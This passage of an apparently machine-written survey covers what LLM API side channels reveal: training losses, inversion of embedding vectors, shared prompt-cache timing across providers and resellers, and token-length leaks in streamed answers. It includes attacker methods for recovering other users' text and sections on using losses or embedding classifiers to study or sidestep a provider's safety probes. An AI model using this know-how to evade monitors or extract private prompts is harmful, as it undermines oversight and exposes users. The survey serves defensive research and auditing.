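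OpenAI's customers can now see losses only for old models, while Google's can still see them for a fairly recent one. Losses also no longer help in attacking models that customers can't tune, except to the extent that text developed on one model works on another.

### What kind of signal a loss is

A loss measures how likely the model is to produce a particular answer to a particular prompt. Someone testing a safeguard can use it to distinguish between two refusals that look identical. If the model refuses both times but the answer the attacker wants is a thousand times more likely the second time, the loss on that answer falls by 6.9.

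A probe measures something the loss doesn't, such as whether a document contains planted instructions, and it may detect them whether or not the model follows them. An attacker who saw the loss fall would know that the model was becoming more likely to follow the instructions, but not whether a probe would flag the document. If a company runs a probe alongside the model without changing the model's weights, the probe's score isn't part of the loss.

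The loss depends on the final hidden states used to predict the target tokens, but it reduces them all to a single number. Labunets and colleagues used that number only to compare possible attacks and did not recover any hidden states.

A loss can also carry information about training data. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) studied membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. A low loss is one of the standard clues that it was. The paper's strongest methods had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78 on versions of Llama 2 that the researchers had fine-tuned. The researchers had full access to those models and to the original Llama 2 for comparison, which a customer of a closed service lacks. They also cite evidence that such methods do little better than guessing on the much larger body of text used in a model's original training.

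## What embedding vectors reveal

An embedding service returns a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model has computed from the customer's text. This list is much closer to a hidden state than a training loss is, because a training loss condenses many hidden states into one number. Companies sell embeddings because they are useful for search, so this is the one channel in which they deliberately expose an internal representation. But the representation usually comes from a different model than the one that writes answers.

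### From a text to one vector

An embedding model splits a text into tokens and computes a hidden state at each position, as a chat model does. It then has to reduce these T hidden states to a single list, or vector. One common method is mean pooling, which takes their average:

e = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) / T

One way to make an embedding vector is to keep only the final hidden state at one position, such as the last. Many services then scale the vector to a Euclidean length of 1. The number of entries doesn't depend on the length of the text. Google's open model GTR-base produces 768 entries, Mistral's mistral-embed produces 1,024, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536.

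Training pushes the vectors of related texts towards each other. A search system measures closeness by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors e and f of length 1, it is the dot product e · f. A company can store the vectors of all its documents in a database, embed each query, and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

Customers can also train a linear classifier on the vectors, which amounts to probing the embedding model's pooled output. This doesn't show them the internal state of a chat model. OpenAI sells text-embedding-3-small separately from its GPT models, and outsiders know little about the embedding model's design beyond a clue from cache timing, which the next section covers.

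The danger comes from someone who obtains other people's vectors, such as a thief or the firm that hosts the database. Most research has therefore focused on how much of the original text they could recover.

### Recovering the text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which reconstructs text from its embedding vector using two models of about 235 million parameters each. The first model produces a first guess at the text from its vector. The second takes the guess, the guess's own vector and the difference between that vector and the original text's vector, and produces a corrected version. This correction step can be repeated.

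One test sentence gave the birth date and birthplace of a German glass artist, Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong day, year and town, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target vector. The fourth guess matched the sentence exactly.

Vec2Text recovered 92.0% of 32-token passages exactly from their GTR-base embeddings after 50 rounds of correction. Its first guess was never exactly right. It exactly recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens from embeddings made with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Partial recovery can still do harm. The method recovered only 26% of short clinical notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full, invented patient names in them.

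Recovering text from its embedding depends mostly on being able to embed each new guess. In a simpler version of the search, a model given the embeddings of its guesses recovered 52.0% of passages, compared with 4.2% for a model without them. But embedding five million training documents cost only about $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices, so this access is cheap.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments with the published inverters. They recovered 94.0% of the GTR-base passages and 8.1% of the longer OpenAI ones. Morris and colleagues had used a separate inverter for short OpenAI texts but never released it, and the one for longer passages recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token ones. An inverter therefore has to suit the length of the texts it targets. Seputis and colleagues also tried leaked passwords, which have little meaning for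 a model to use. They recovered 36% of weak passwords and 4% of strong ones from OpenAI's vectors, and none from GTR-base's.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report the newest test on commercial services in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They trained Vec2Text inverters for three embedding models and tested each on 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

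| Type of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

GTR-base appears in both studies, and its rate for encyclopedia text fell from 92% in the Morris study to 9% in the later one. But Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and a much narrower search, and they trained their inverters on different text, so their rates don't show that newer models are safer than the ones Morris and colleagues attacked. The high rate for health questions may partly reflect stock phrasing, such as questions that begin by asking for the symptoms of something. Elaasar and Lopes ran no control in which the inverter had to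 guess without the vector, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Inversion with few or no examples

Vec2Text needs a new inverter, trained on millions of example texts, for every embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSInvert, a method without that requirement. An ordinary language model proposes text, and ZSInvert keeps the proposals whose vectors lie closest to the target. A separate correction model, trained once on 400 documents embedded with one model, then revises the wording. It also worked for three other embedding models.

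ZSInvert recovers the gist better than the wording. Its token F1 score for word overlap was between 50 and 60 out of 100 on web passages. Its reconstruction of an Enron email congratulating someone on a promotion was garbled but still mentioned the promotion and the new job title. GPT-4 classified 82% to 92% of such reconstructions as leaking "any information" about the original. This is a lenient test, but even a partial leak would be enough to reveal many real secrets.

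*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares these methods by what each requires. ALGEN uses a small leaked sample to learn a linear map from the victim's vectors to those of a model the attacker controls. Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked sample but has to query the embedding model. TEIA needs no queries, but it needs some leaked pairs of texts and vectors, and its reconstructions are rough. Every method in the comparison requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs.

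Keeping an embedding model's identity secret is a weak defence. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that the documents a search system returns can be enough to identify its embedding model from a list of candidates, even when the system shows neither vectors nor similarity scores.

### Translating between embedding spaces

Someone who steals a database may have neither leaked pairs nor access to the model that produced the vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such vectors could be translated into a known model's vectors. Two embedding models give different numbers for the same sentence, but both place related sentences near each other. If the overall arrangements are similar enough, an attacker should be able to line up the two spaces without knowing which vectors correspond.

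The vec2vec method trains a translator with three main requirements. Translated vectors must be indistinguishable from genuine ones, translating a vector into the other model's space and back must recover the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between vectors. The translator was trained on a million vectors from each of two models, with the two sets computed from entirely different texts.

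The researchers tested each translated vector by checking whether its nearest neighbour among 8,192 genuine vectors was the one for the same text. Between models of different architectures, it was for 82% to 100% of texts, while comparing the untranslated vectors did no better than chance. Between models built on the same architecture, the untranslated vectors already matched almost perfectly, so those pairs are a weak test of the method.

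Results varied much more on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the match rate ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, the rate ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. All the models were open.

They then ran a zero-shot inverter on translated vectors of 50 Enron emails and used GPT-4o to judge whether the output revealed anything about each email. For the best pairs of models, it did so for as many as 80% of the emails. The leaked details included names, dates and a lunch order. The attacker recovered them without access to the model that produced the vectors, though the output was far from a word-for-word copy of the emails.

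### Injectivity and practical inversion

When inversion fails, the missing words may be absent from the vector or merely hard to extract. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) supports the second explanation for the models it covers, because different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state at the last position. Someone could still build an exception on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

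In practice, the two closest final states of Llama 3.1 8B among 100,000 prompts were 0.62 apart, far above the 0.000001 threshold for a collision. The smallest gap at the first layer was only 0.001, which is still above the threshold. Storing the weights in 4 bits, which breaks the proof's assumptions, produced no collisions either.

Exact recovery of a prompt has so far required the hidden states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues used these to recover all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the prompt can be recovered one token at a time. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 20-token prompt requires testing at most about a million candidates. Someone with only the last state would face about 10^94 possible prompts and couldn't confirm the first token before guessing the others.

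*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) cautions against reading too much into tests that find no collisions, because hidden states contain so many numbers that almost any model will give distinct outputs for any finite set of inputs. The paper therefore calls a model invertible only if someone can find an inverse in practice. This definition is consistent with the theorem and more useful for judging a leak. By that standard, a full sequence of hidden states is invertible, but exact recovery from the last state alone remains unproven in practice.

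The theorem also doesn't apply directly to every embedding service, because it covers only the last-position state of models that process text from left to right. GTR-base processes text in both directions, and a pooled vector averages over positions. For such models, the evidence comes from experiments like those with Vec2Text, which often succeed on short texts but seldom on long ones.

### How much noise stops inversion

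*TextCrafter* (2025) sets two conflicting goals for a protected embedding: reconstructions must get worse, while results on the customer's own task stay the same. Morris and colleagues tested how well random noise meets both goals by adding an independent error to each number in GTR-base's vectors. They measured search quality by NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. BLEU scores a reconstruction from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with the original.

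| Standard deviation of the noise | Search quality | BLEU of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise of 0.01 looks close to ideal, since it ruined the reconstructions but reduced search quality by only 2%. Across 768 numbers, errors of 0.01 add up to a displacement of 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28, which is large for a vector of length 1. This displacement barely affects search because nearly all of it is at right angles to any given query, so the similarity between a noisy document vector and a fixed query of length 1 changes by only about 0.01.

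The same arithmetic applies to a linear classifier, whose score is also a product of two vectors. Noise that hides a text's wording may therefore do little to hide its subject. Morris and colleagues warn that a low BLEU score doesn't rule out coarser inferences, such as which area of medicine a note concerns.

Their inverter had also never seen noisy vectors in training. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who prepares for the noise. Vec2Text corrects a guess by comparing two vectors, and if the service adds fresh noise to both, the errors combine to about 0.39. The corrections then respond to the noise instead of the text's meaning. Wang and colleagues added a network that removes some of the noise first, and trained it without clean vectors.

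At a noise level of 0.01, an inverter trained on clean GTR-base vectors scored 13.5 BLEU. Training on noisy vectors raised the score to 19.2, and the denoising network raised it to 48.8, compared with 62.5 without noise. The score was still 39.7 when the noise was twice what the network had trained on. Recovering the stolen text doesn't involve repeated requests, so the fixed noise that stops attackers from averaging logprobs wouldn't help here.

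Zhang and colleagues reported that ZSInvert still kept its F1 of 50 to 60 at noise of 0.01. At the same noise level, Wang and colleagues later found an F1 of only 15 on GTR-base and 12 on another open model, GTE-base. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker query a noise-free copy of the model, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, noise of 0.01 isn't a reliable defense against a prepared attacker. At 0.1, ZSInvert's F1 fell to between 30 and 38, but that much noise also makes the vectors useless for search.

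### Rounding and pooling

Seputis and colleagues tested rounding each number to 8 bits, which allows about 256 different values. Search quality barely changed on any of five datasets. BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments, and from 35.9 to 27.3 on short questions from Quora.

The first drop is surprisingly large. If the largest number in a vector is 0.2, rounding to 8 bits moves each number by at most about 0.0008. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, slightly larger random errors lowered the BLEU score by only a tenth, so something besides lost precision may explain part of the result. The inverters were also trained only on unrounded vectors. An attacker who trained on rounded ones might do better, just as training on noisy vectors helped against noise.

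Another approach is to return less detail. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) averages hidden states over blocks of four tokens and then adds noise. Zero-shot inversion recovered no meaningful wording from these noisy averages, though a method trained to remove the noise would be a harder test.

No defence described here has both kept search working and withstood an attacker who adapted to it. Elaasar and Lopes recommend controlling who can read stored vectors and deleting them on the same schedule as their source texts.

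### What a classifier on embeddings says about another model

Someone testing a chat model's safeguards could train a classifier on embeddings and use it as a stand-in for the company's probe. The classifier could learn to recognise requests for help with hacking, because an embedding preserves much of a text's meaning. If the company's probe mainly tracks what a request is about, the classifier's scores may often agree with the probe's. Dong and colleagues' probe on Qwen3-8B judged other models' transcripts well, which shows that this kind of substitution can work.

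This agreement comes from the text, not from any access to the chat model. The embedding of a request is the same whichever chat model later processes it, but a chat model's hidden states also depend on its training and on any hidden instructions before the request. If those instructions say that the user works for a security firm, the chat model may treat a question about malware differently, but the embedding of the question won't change. An embedding also can't show whether the chat model has detected a trick or is about to answer deceptively.

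Two embedding models can also be similar overall but differ on particular texts. Raelijohn and colleagues cite a comparison in which models with similar representations returned largely different documents in their top ten results. These differences matter to someone studying a safeguard, who cares most about requests near the threshold.

Translating embeddings into the chat model's hidden states may not reliably get round this. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) tested a related idea on news articles and their pictures, applying a classifier trained on one model's vectors to translated vectors from another. Accuracy depended on the pair of models. In Jha and colleagues' tests on medical records, ten guesses included a correct disease description for 76% to 100% of records with a model's own vectors, but for 9% to 36% after translation between different architectures.

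All of those translations were between embedding models, which have similar training goals. Jha and colleagues' hypothesis covers only networks with the same objective, so it doesn't cover translation between an embedding model and a chat model, which learns to predict the next token. Their method also needs a large sample of vectors from both models. In one test, 50,000 vectors from the unknown model gave a match rate of 81%, but 10,000 gave only 1%. Current APIs don't give customers such a sample of a chat model's hidden states.

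## Response delays and shared caches

Every API customer can measure how long a reply takes to start, and a provider can't withhold that information the way it can withhold logprobs. The delay depends largely on how much work the server has to do. Servers avoid much of this work by caching what they computed for earlier prompts and reusing it, so if customers share a cache, one customer's delay can reveal what another customer sent.

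### What the server stores

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its reply. At each layer and position, it uses the hidden state to compute two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. At later positions, the model uses the keys to determine which earlier positions are relevant, then takes in information from the matching values. It needs these keys and values again for every token it writes, so the server keeps them in memory in a key-value cache, or KV cache.

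Prompt caching reuses the stored keys and values for other requests. In a chat model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values for the beginning of a prompt are the same whatever comes next. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that has processed "The quick brown fox jumps". The server can reuse its work on the first four words for "The quick brown fox runs", but nothing for "A quick brown fox jumps", because the first word is different.

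In practice, providers require much longer matches. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI turns caching on by default for supported models and charges up to 95% less for reused tokens. According to its *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can cut the time to the first token by up to 80%.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second and everything else adds 0.2 seconds. The reply to a new 5,000-token prompt starts after 0.7 seconds. If the first 4,000 tokens are already in the cache, the server has to process only 1,000, and the reply starts after 0.3 seconds. A customer who has never sent those 4,000 tokens before can infer from the shorter delay that someone else recently did.

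Real delays also vary with network conditions and how busy the server is, so one fast reply may have nothing to do with the cache. Some APIs remove this uncertainty by reporting how many tokens came from the cache.

### An audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues developed a statistical test for prompt caching and ran it on 17 API providers in September and October 2024. They collected one set of response times from prompts whose beginning they had already sent and another from new prompts. The prompts were 5,000 random letters, so nobody else was likely to have sent the same ones. Without caching, both sets of times should follow the same distribution.

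They compared the sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F(t) is the share of replies that start within t seconds, the test finds the largest value of

F_repeated(t) − F_new(t)

over all times t. For example, if 70% of replies to repeated prompts start within half a second but only 10% of replies to new ones do, the gap at that point is 0.6. The test then gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the service does no caching. The researchers reported caching only if this probability was below one in a hundred million, with an even stricter threshold when they ran several tests on the same service.

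Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, they found this only for an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

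A negative result doesn't prove that a provider has no cache. DeepSeek's API reported that it was reusing tokens, but the researchers found no significant difference in its response times. On three services they studied more closely, they could detect reuse fairly well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but accuracy fell towards chance as prompts got shorter.

The audit also found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small responded faster to a prompt that shared only its beginning with an earlier one. The embedding changed with the ending, so the service wasn't returning a stored answer. A model that reads text in both directions couldn't reuse the keys and values from the shared beginning, because changing the ending would change them. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model, if it is a transformer, is decoder-only, the left-to-right design that chat models use. OpenAI had not published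 this detail, which is a fixed property of the model, like its hidden size.

The researchers notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as stopping cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI stopped sharing its embedding model's cache between customers before the paper came out.

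### Recovering other people's prompts

The simplest way to exploit a shared cache is to check a guess. Someone who has obtained what looks like a company's confidential prompt could find out whether anyone is using it. Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder, because the attacker has to guess the text piece by piece, and one wrong piece prevents everything after it from matching. Each guess also enters the cache, so a later fast reply may result from the attacker's own earlier request. In preliminary experiments, Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect a single additional token, and they did not find a practical way to extract prompts.

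Attacks that recover prompts have mostly run in controlled settings. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) credits Song and colleagues with the first such attack, in 2024, against the open-source serving program vLLM. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists a success rate of 89% for that attack, with about 113 requests per recovered token. For another attack, PromptPeek, it lists 95% to 99%, with 148 to 306 requests per token.

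These rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on live services. Gu and colleagues point out that Song and colleagues ran their attack without network delays, knew what kinds of prompts to expect and could clear the cache between measurements. PromptPeek also ran on a server that the researchers controlled.

Checking whether a known text is cached takes far less effort. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, tested this on open serving software, mainly vLLM running Llama 3.1 8B. They measured success by the test's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text was in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it was not. Guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. With recorded real traffic using up to half of one server's capacity, a single check had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of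 256 tokens or more.

In a more realistic demonstration, a user put questions to a system that retrieved passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. An observer who knew when the user asked a question, but not what it was, tried to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The observer was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% when it was at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing.

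Sun and Xiao did not test a live service, where they would not know the server settings. The advantage for 1,024-token texts fell to between 0.60 and 0.71 when they spread the traffic over four servers. False alarms also matter when an attacker checks many texts. If one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, the chance that a positive answer is correct could be as low as 14%, based on their data.

### What providers promise and what resellers undo

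OpenAI and Anthropic both document limits on cache sharing. When it announced prompt caching, OpenAI stated that organisations do not share caches. According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic separates caches on its own API by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, it separates them by organisation. Sun and Xiao, who consulted the documentation in October 2026, report that Fireworks gives timing attacks as a reason for isolating caches.

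Independent tests support these promises for customers who deal with a provider directly. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts.

Cache sharing reappeared when the same requests went through the gateway OpenRouter. By default, OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all OpenRouter customers as one organisation. Groq's token counts showed cache reuse between OpenRouter customers every time, and Fireworks's response times gave strong evidence of it. For OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests showed reuse. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys. Fahey first reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025.

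Sun and colleagues found that cache reuse between accounts persisted in 2026. Of 28 popular closed chat models on OpenRouter, they detected reuse in 12, found none in one, got inconclusive results for 11, and did not test the other four. They relied on the reported number of cached tokens rather than timing.

On one live reseller route, Sun and colleagues also recovered an eight-word secret they had planted. They knew each word was one of four candidates, which left 4⁸, or 65,536, possible secrets. The experiment took 258 requests, including the controls. They estimate that the same method would need about 98,000 requests if there were 2,048 possible words at each position. They found no stable way to recover arbitrary text from a live service.

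The longer text stays in the cache, the longer anyone who shares the account, including customers of the same reseller, has to check what others have sent. OpenAI originally cleared unused entries within an hour, but on 29 May 2026 it made 24 hours the default for organisations without a zero data retention agreement.

### The cost of separate caches

Giving each customer a separate cache is the most direct defence, because one customer's requests then can't reuse text cached for another. Gu and colleagues expected this to preserve most of the benefit of caching, since different people rarely send long prompts that begin the same way.

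AI agents weaken that assumption. Every user of a coding agent may send the same long instructions and tool descriptions before their own request. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public sets of such instructions, and each exceeded 1,024 tokens. In three datasets that Chu and colleagues examined, the rate of reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%.

Measurements of the overhead vary accordingly. Some come from *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), which compares isolation with its own defence. All figures below are relative to a cache that every customer shares.

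| Source | Test | Cost of separate caches |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | First token 2.3–8.9% later |
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | First token 8.3–38.9% later |
| Yan and Zhang | A 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load | First token about 45% later |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated requests to agents | Token cost 2.29–3.14 times as high |

The last figure is so high because the simulation gave every request a long public opening and priced reused tokens at a tenth of the normal rate. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep different organisations' caches separate and accept the cost. Separating every user of a reseller would require the reseller to identify each user to the provider, and the provider to enforce the separation. Sun and colleagues found no provider that offered this to API customers.

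### Sharing only some text

A provider can reduce the cost by sharing text that reveals nothing private. In the same simulation, sharing only public instructions that an operator had checked raised the token cost by just 1.7% to 2.5%. This works when the public part comes first and the operator knows exactly where it ends.

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, automatically decides which cached text to share between users. It stores all new text as private, then checks it in the background. Simple rules look for items such as phone numbers, a small classifier screens the rest, and a larger model handles doubtful cases. SafeKV shares only text that passes, and makes it private again if the pattern of reuse looks suspicious. Compared with full isolation, it reduced the extra delay before the first token by up to 41% and processed up to 2.66 times as many requests in a given time.

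The protection depends on the checks being right, and even a correct decision can leave private information exposed. A leaflet about an illness may be public, but the fact that a particular company's system has just retrieved it might be secret. Sun and Xiao's Wikipedia test exploited this kind of information, since every passage was public and only the user's choice of question was private.

### Adding delay

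Gu and colleagues suggest that a provider could delay replies that use the cache so that they take as long as replies that don't. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing time. Chu and colleagues object that uncached replies are sometimes very slow, so the provider would have to delay cached replies to match the slow ones. Caching can cut the time to the first token by up to 73%, and these delays would remove most of that benefit.

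Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, limits the delay to suspicious traffic. It counts how many different continuations an account tries after the same sensitive beginning, and starts adding delay when the count gets too high. On the open serving program SGLang, it reduced the success rate of three published attacks to roughly that of guessing, while handling up to 1.6 times as many requests as isolation. Its main configuration doesn't delay the first guess. That makes sense against someone reconstructing a long secret, but it doesn't stop someone who has only one text to check.

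Hiding the delay of the matching request may not be enough either, because when a server skips part of its work, every request waiting behind the matching one starts earlier. Sun and Xiao showed that these other requests can reveal the skipped work even if the matching request looks exactly like an uncached one. Their test still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang under this defence. They did not test Mirage, but it also lets the server move on to other work early.

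Random delays have to be large to help. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. Against that noise, Sun and Xiao still had an advantage of at least 0.986 for cached texts of 1,024 tokens or more. An attacker can average out the noise over several replies, as with noisy scores. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the test.

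Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit. If a customer can't tell whether other people's text is in the cache, that customer can't be getting faster replies because of it. More precisely, suppose that a defence limits the advantage to ε, that k other accounts have sent a text, and that the customer's average delay can vary within a range of R seconds. The customer's average saving from that text is then at most

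R × k × ε

With invented values of R = 1 second, k = 10 and ε = 0.01, the saving is at most 0.1 seconds. The proof applies to customers who stay within rate limits and depends on some assumptions about how the other accounts behave. Under those conditions, a provider that allows no leak can keep the savings for itself but can't pass them on to customers.

### Delays and the values of hidden states

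A fast reply shows that a cache entry exists and gives a rough idea of how much text matched. It doesn't reveal the cached keys and values, which come directly from hidden states and would give someone who could read them much of what a probe needs.

A dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token, performs the same multiplications whatever numbers a hidden state contains. Sun and Xiao therefore assume that processing time depends only on the number of tokens and requests, the length of their contexts, and noise unrelated to the cached text. On that assumption, two uncached prompts of the same length take equally long to process, even if one is harmless and the other would trigger a probe.

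Mixture-of-experts models are a possible exception. They use the hidden state to choose which weights to apply to each token, so a text's content can affect how long the server takes. Sun and Xiao therefore exclude these models from their proofs. They tested one, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but only to see whether a text was in the cache. None of these timing studies reports a delay that tracks the values in a hidden state, though none was designed to find one. Speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation, can also make the timing of later tokens depend on content, but this matters mainly for eavesdroppers on streamed answers.

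Cache timing is not known to help someone test their own prompts against a safeguard. If the model refuses the same long prompt twice, the second refusal may arrive sooner because the server has stored its work on the prompt, even if a probe would score both requests the same.

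## Packet sizes and timing in streamed answers

Cache timing affects the wait before a reply begins. As the server streams the reply, an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record the size and arrival time of each piece of text.

Most research on packet sizes and timing is about privacy, because an observer usually wants to know what someone else is discussing. But the size and speed of the packets can also depend on how easy the text was to predict, which reflects the model's computation.

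### Why encryption leaves the length visible

AI services encrypt their connections with TLS, the standard protocol for secure websites. Modern versions mostly use ciphers that combine each byte of a message with a byte from a secret, random-looking sequence. This hides every character but adds only a constant amount, C, to the length:

encrypted size = original size + C

An observer learns the length of every token if the server sends an answer one token at a time, but only the total length if it sends the whole answer at once. A token usually includes the space before a word, so the lengths for "I have an itchy rash." are 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1. Some services resend the whole text so far with each new token, but the increase in size from one packet to the next gives the same numbers.

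Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described this leak in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). Of the 16 services they examined, 11 exposed token lengths, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Three others may have, and Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot did not.

### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Many sentences share the same token lengths. An observer who knows that a sentence reads "She has a … and a …", with a four-letter noun followed by a five-letter one, still has nearly 800,000 ways to complete it. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a language model to turn token lengths into likely English. The model reconstructed an answer roughly one sentence at a time, using each sentence as context for the next. They trained it on GPT-4's answers because chatbots reuse the same openings and phrases.

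They tested it on 10,000 other GPT-4 answers and counted a reconstruction as successful if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original's.

| Part of the answer | Similarity above 0.5 | Similarity above 0.9 | Every character correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening segment | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Whole answer | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The threshold of 0.5 is lenient. In one case that passed, the original was about how certain foods help with mental focus and productivity, but the reconstruction was about how they help with weight loss and inflammation. An observer would have learned that the user was asking about food but been wrong about why.

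Much of the attack's success came from learning GPT-4's writing style. A version trained on ordinary web text succeeded on only about 5% of opening segments. On live traffic without extra grouping of tokens, the attack succeeded on 38% of opening segments for ChatGPT in a browser, 41% for Copilot and 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

### How speculative decoding changes the rhythm

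A large model normally runs once for every token it writes. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single run, which takes far less time than writing them one after another. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own choice.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rule for accepting drafted tokens. Suppose the small model drafts a token to which it gives probability q and the large model gives probability p. The server accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement only from tokens that the large model rates as more likely than the small model does. Under this rule, the final text follows the large model's probabilities exactly, and the quality of the drafts affects only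 the speed.

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the large model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Suppose for simplicity that only one other token is possible, and that a small model gives its own probabilities:

| Next token | Large model (p) | Small model (q) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| "the" | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Other | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

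The chance that the server accepts the draft is the sum of the last column, 0.84. In general it is

α = Σ_i min(p_i, q_i)

which equals 1 when the two models agree completely and falls as their probabilities diverge.

When the text is easy to predict, the small model is usually right and the server accepts long runs of drafted tokens. If four tokens are drafted at a time and each has a 90% chance of acceptance, the server accepts an average of 3.1 per check. At 50%, the average is 0.9. Predictable text therefore arrives in larger packets if the server puts all the accepted tokens in one packet, or in quick bursts of packets if it sends each token separately.

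### What timing reveals

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) timed three versions of GPT-4 on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version took equally long on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on them. OpenAI had evidently adopted some method that spends less time on easy text, but Carlini and Nasr could not tell whether it was speculative decoding.

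They then tested what an eavesdropper could learn from these differences. On open models with five speed-up methods, a classifier could tell medical advice conversations from coding conversations 89.5% to 99.8% of the time after about ten messages. On the ChatGPT website, using packet sizes as well as timing, it was right 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o after a single reply, compared with 50% for guessing. It also identified, about half the time, which of ten languages a story was written in.

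These are coarse distinctions, and the timing patterns did not always last. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's timing worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Classifiers trained on Claude's timing stayed accurate throughout the month.

In experiments on Claude 3 Opus, the researchers could tell two particular prompts apart from timing alone only 60% of the time, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. The packet sizes revealed how many tokens each packet held. Once the researchers used them to correct for the grouping, they were right every time.

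### What accepted drafts add to packet sizes

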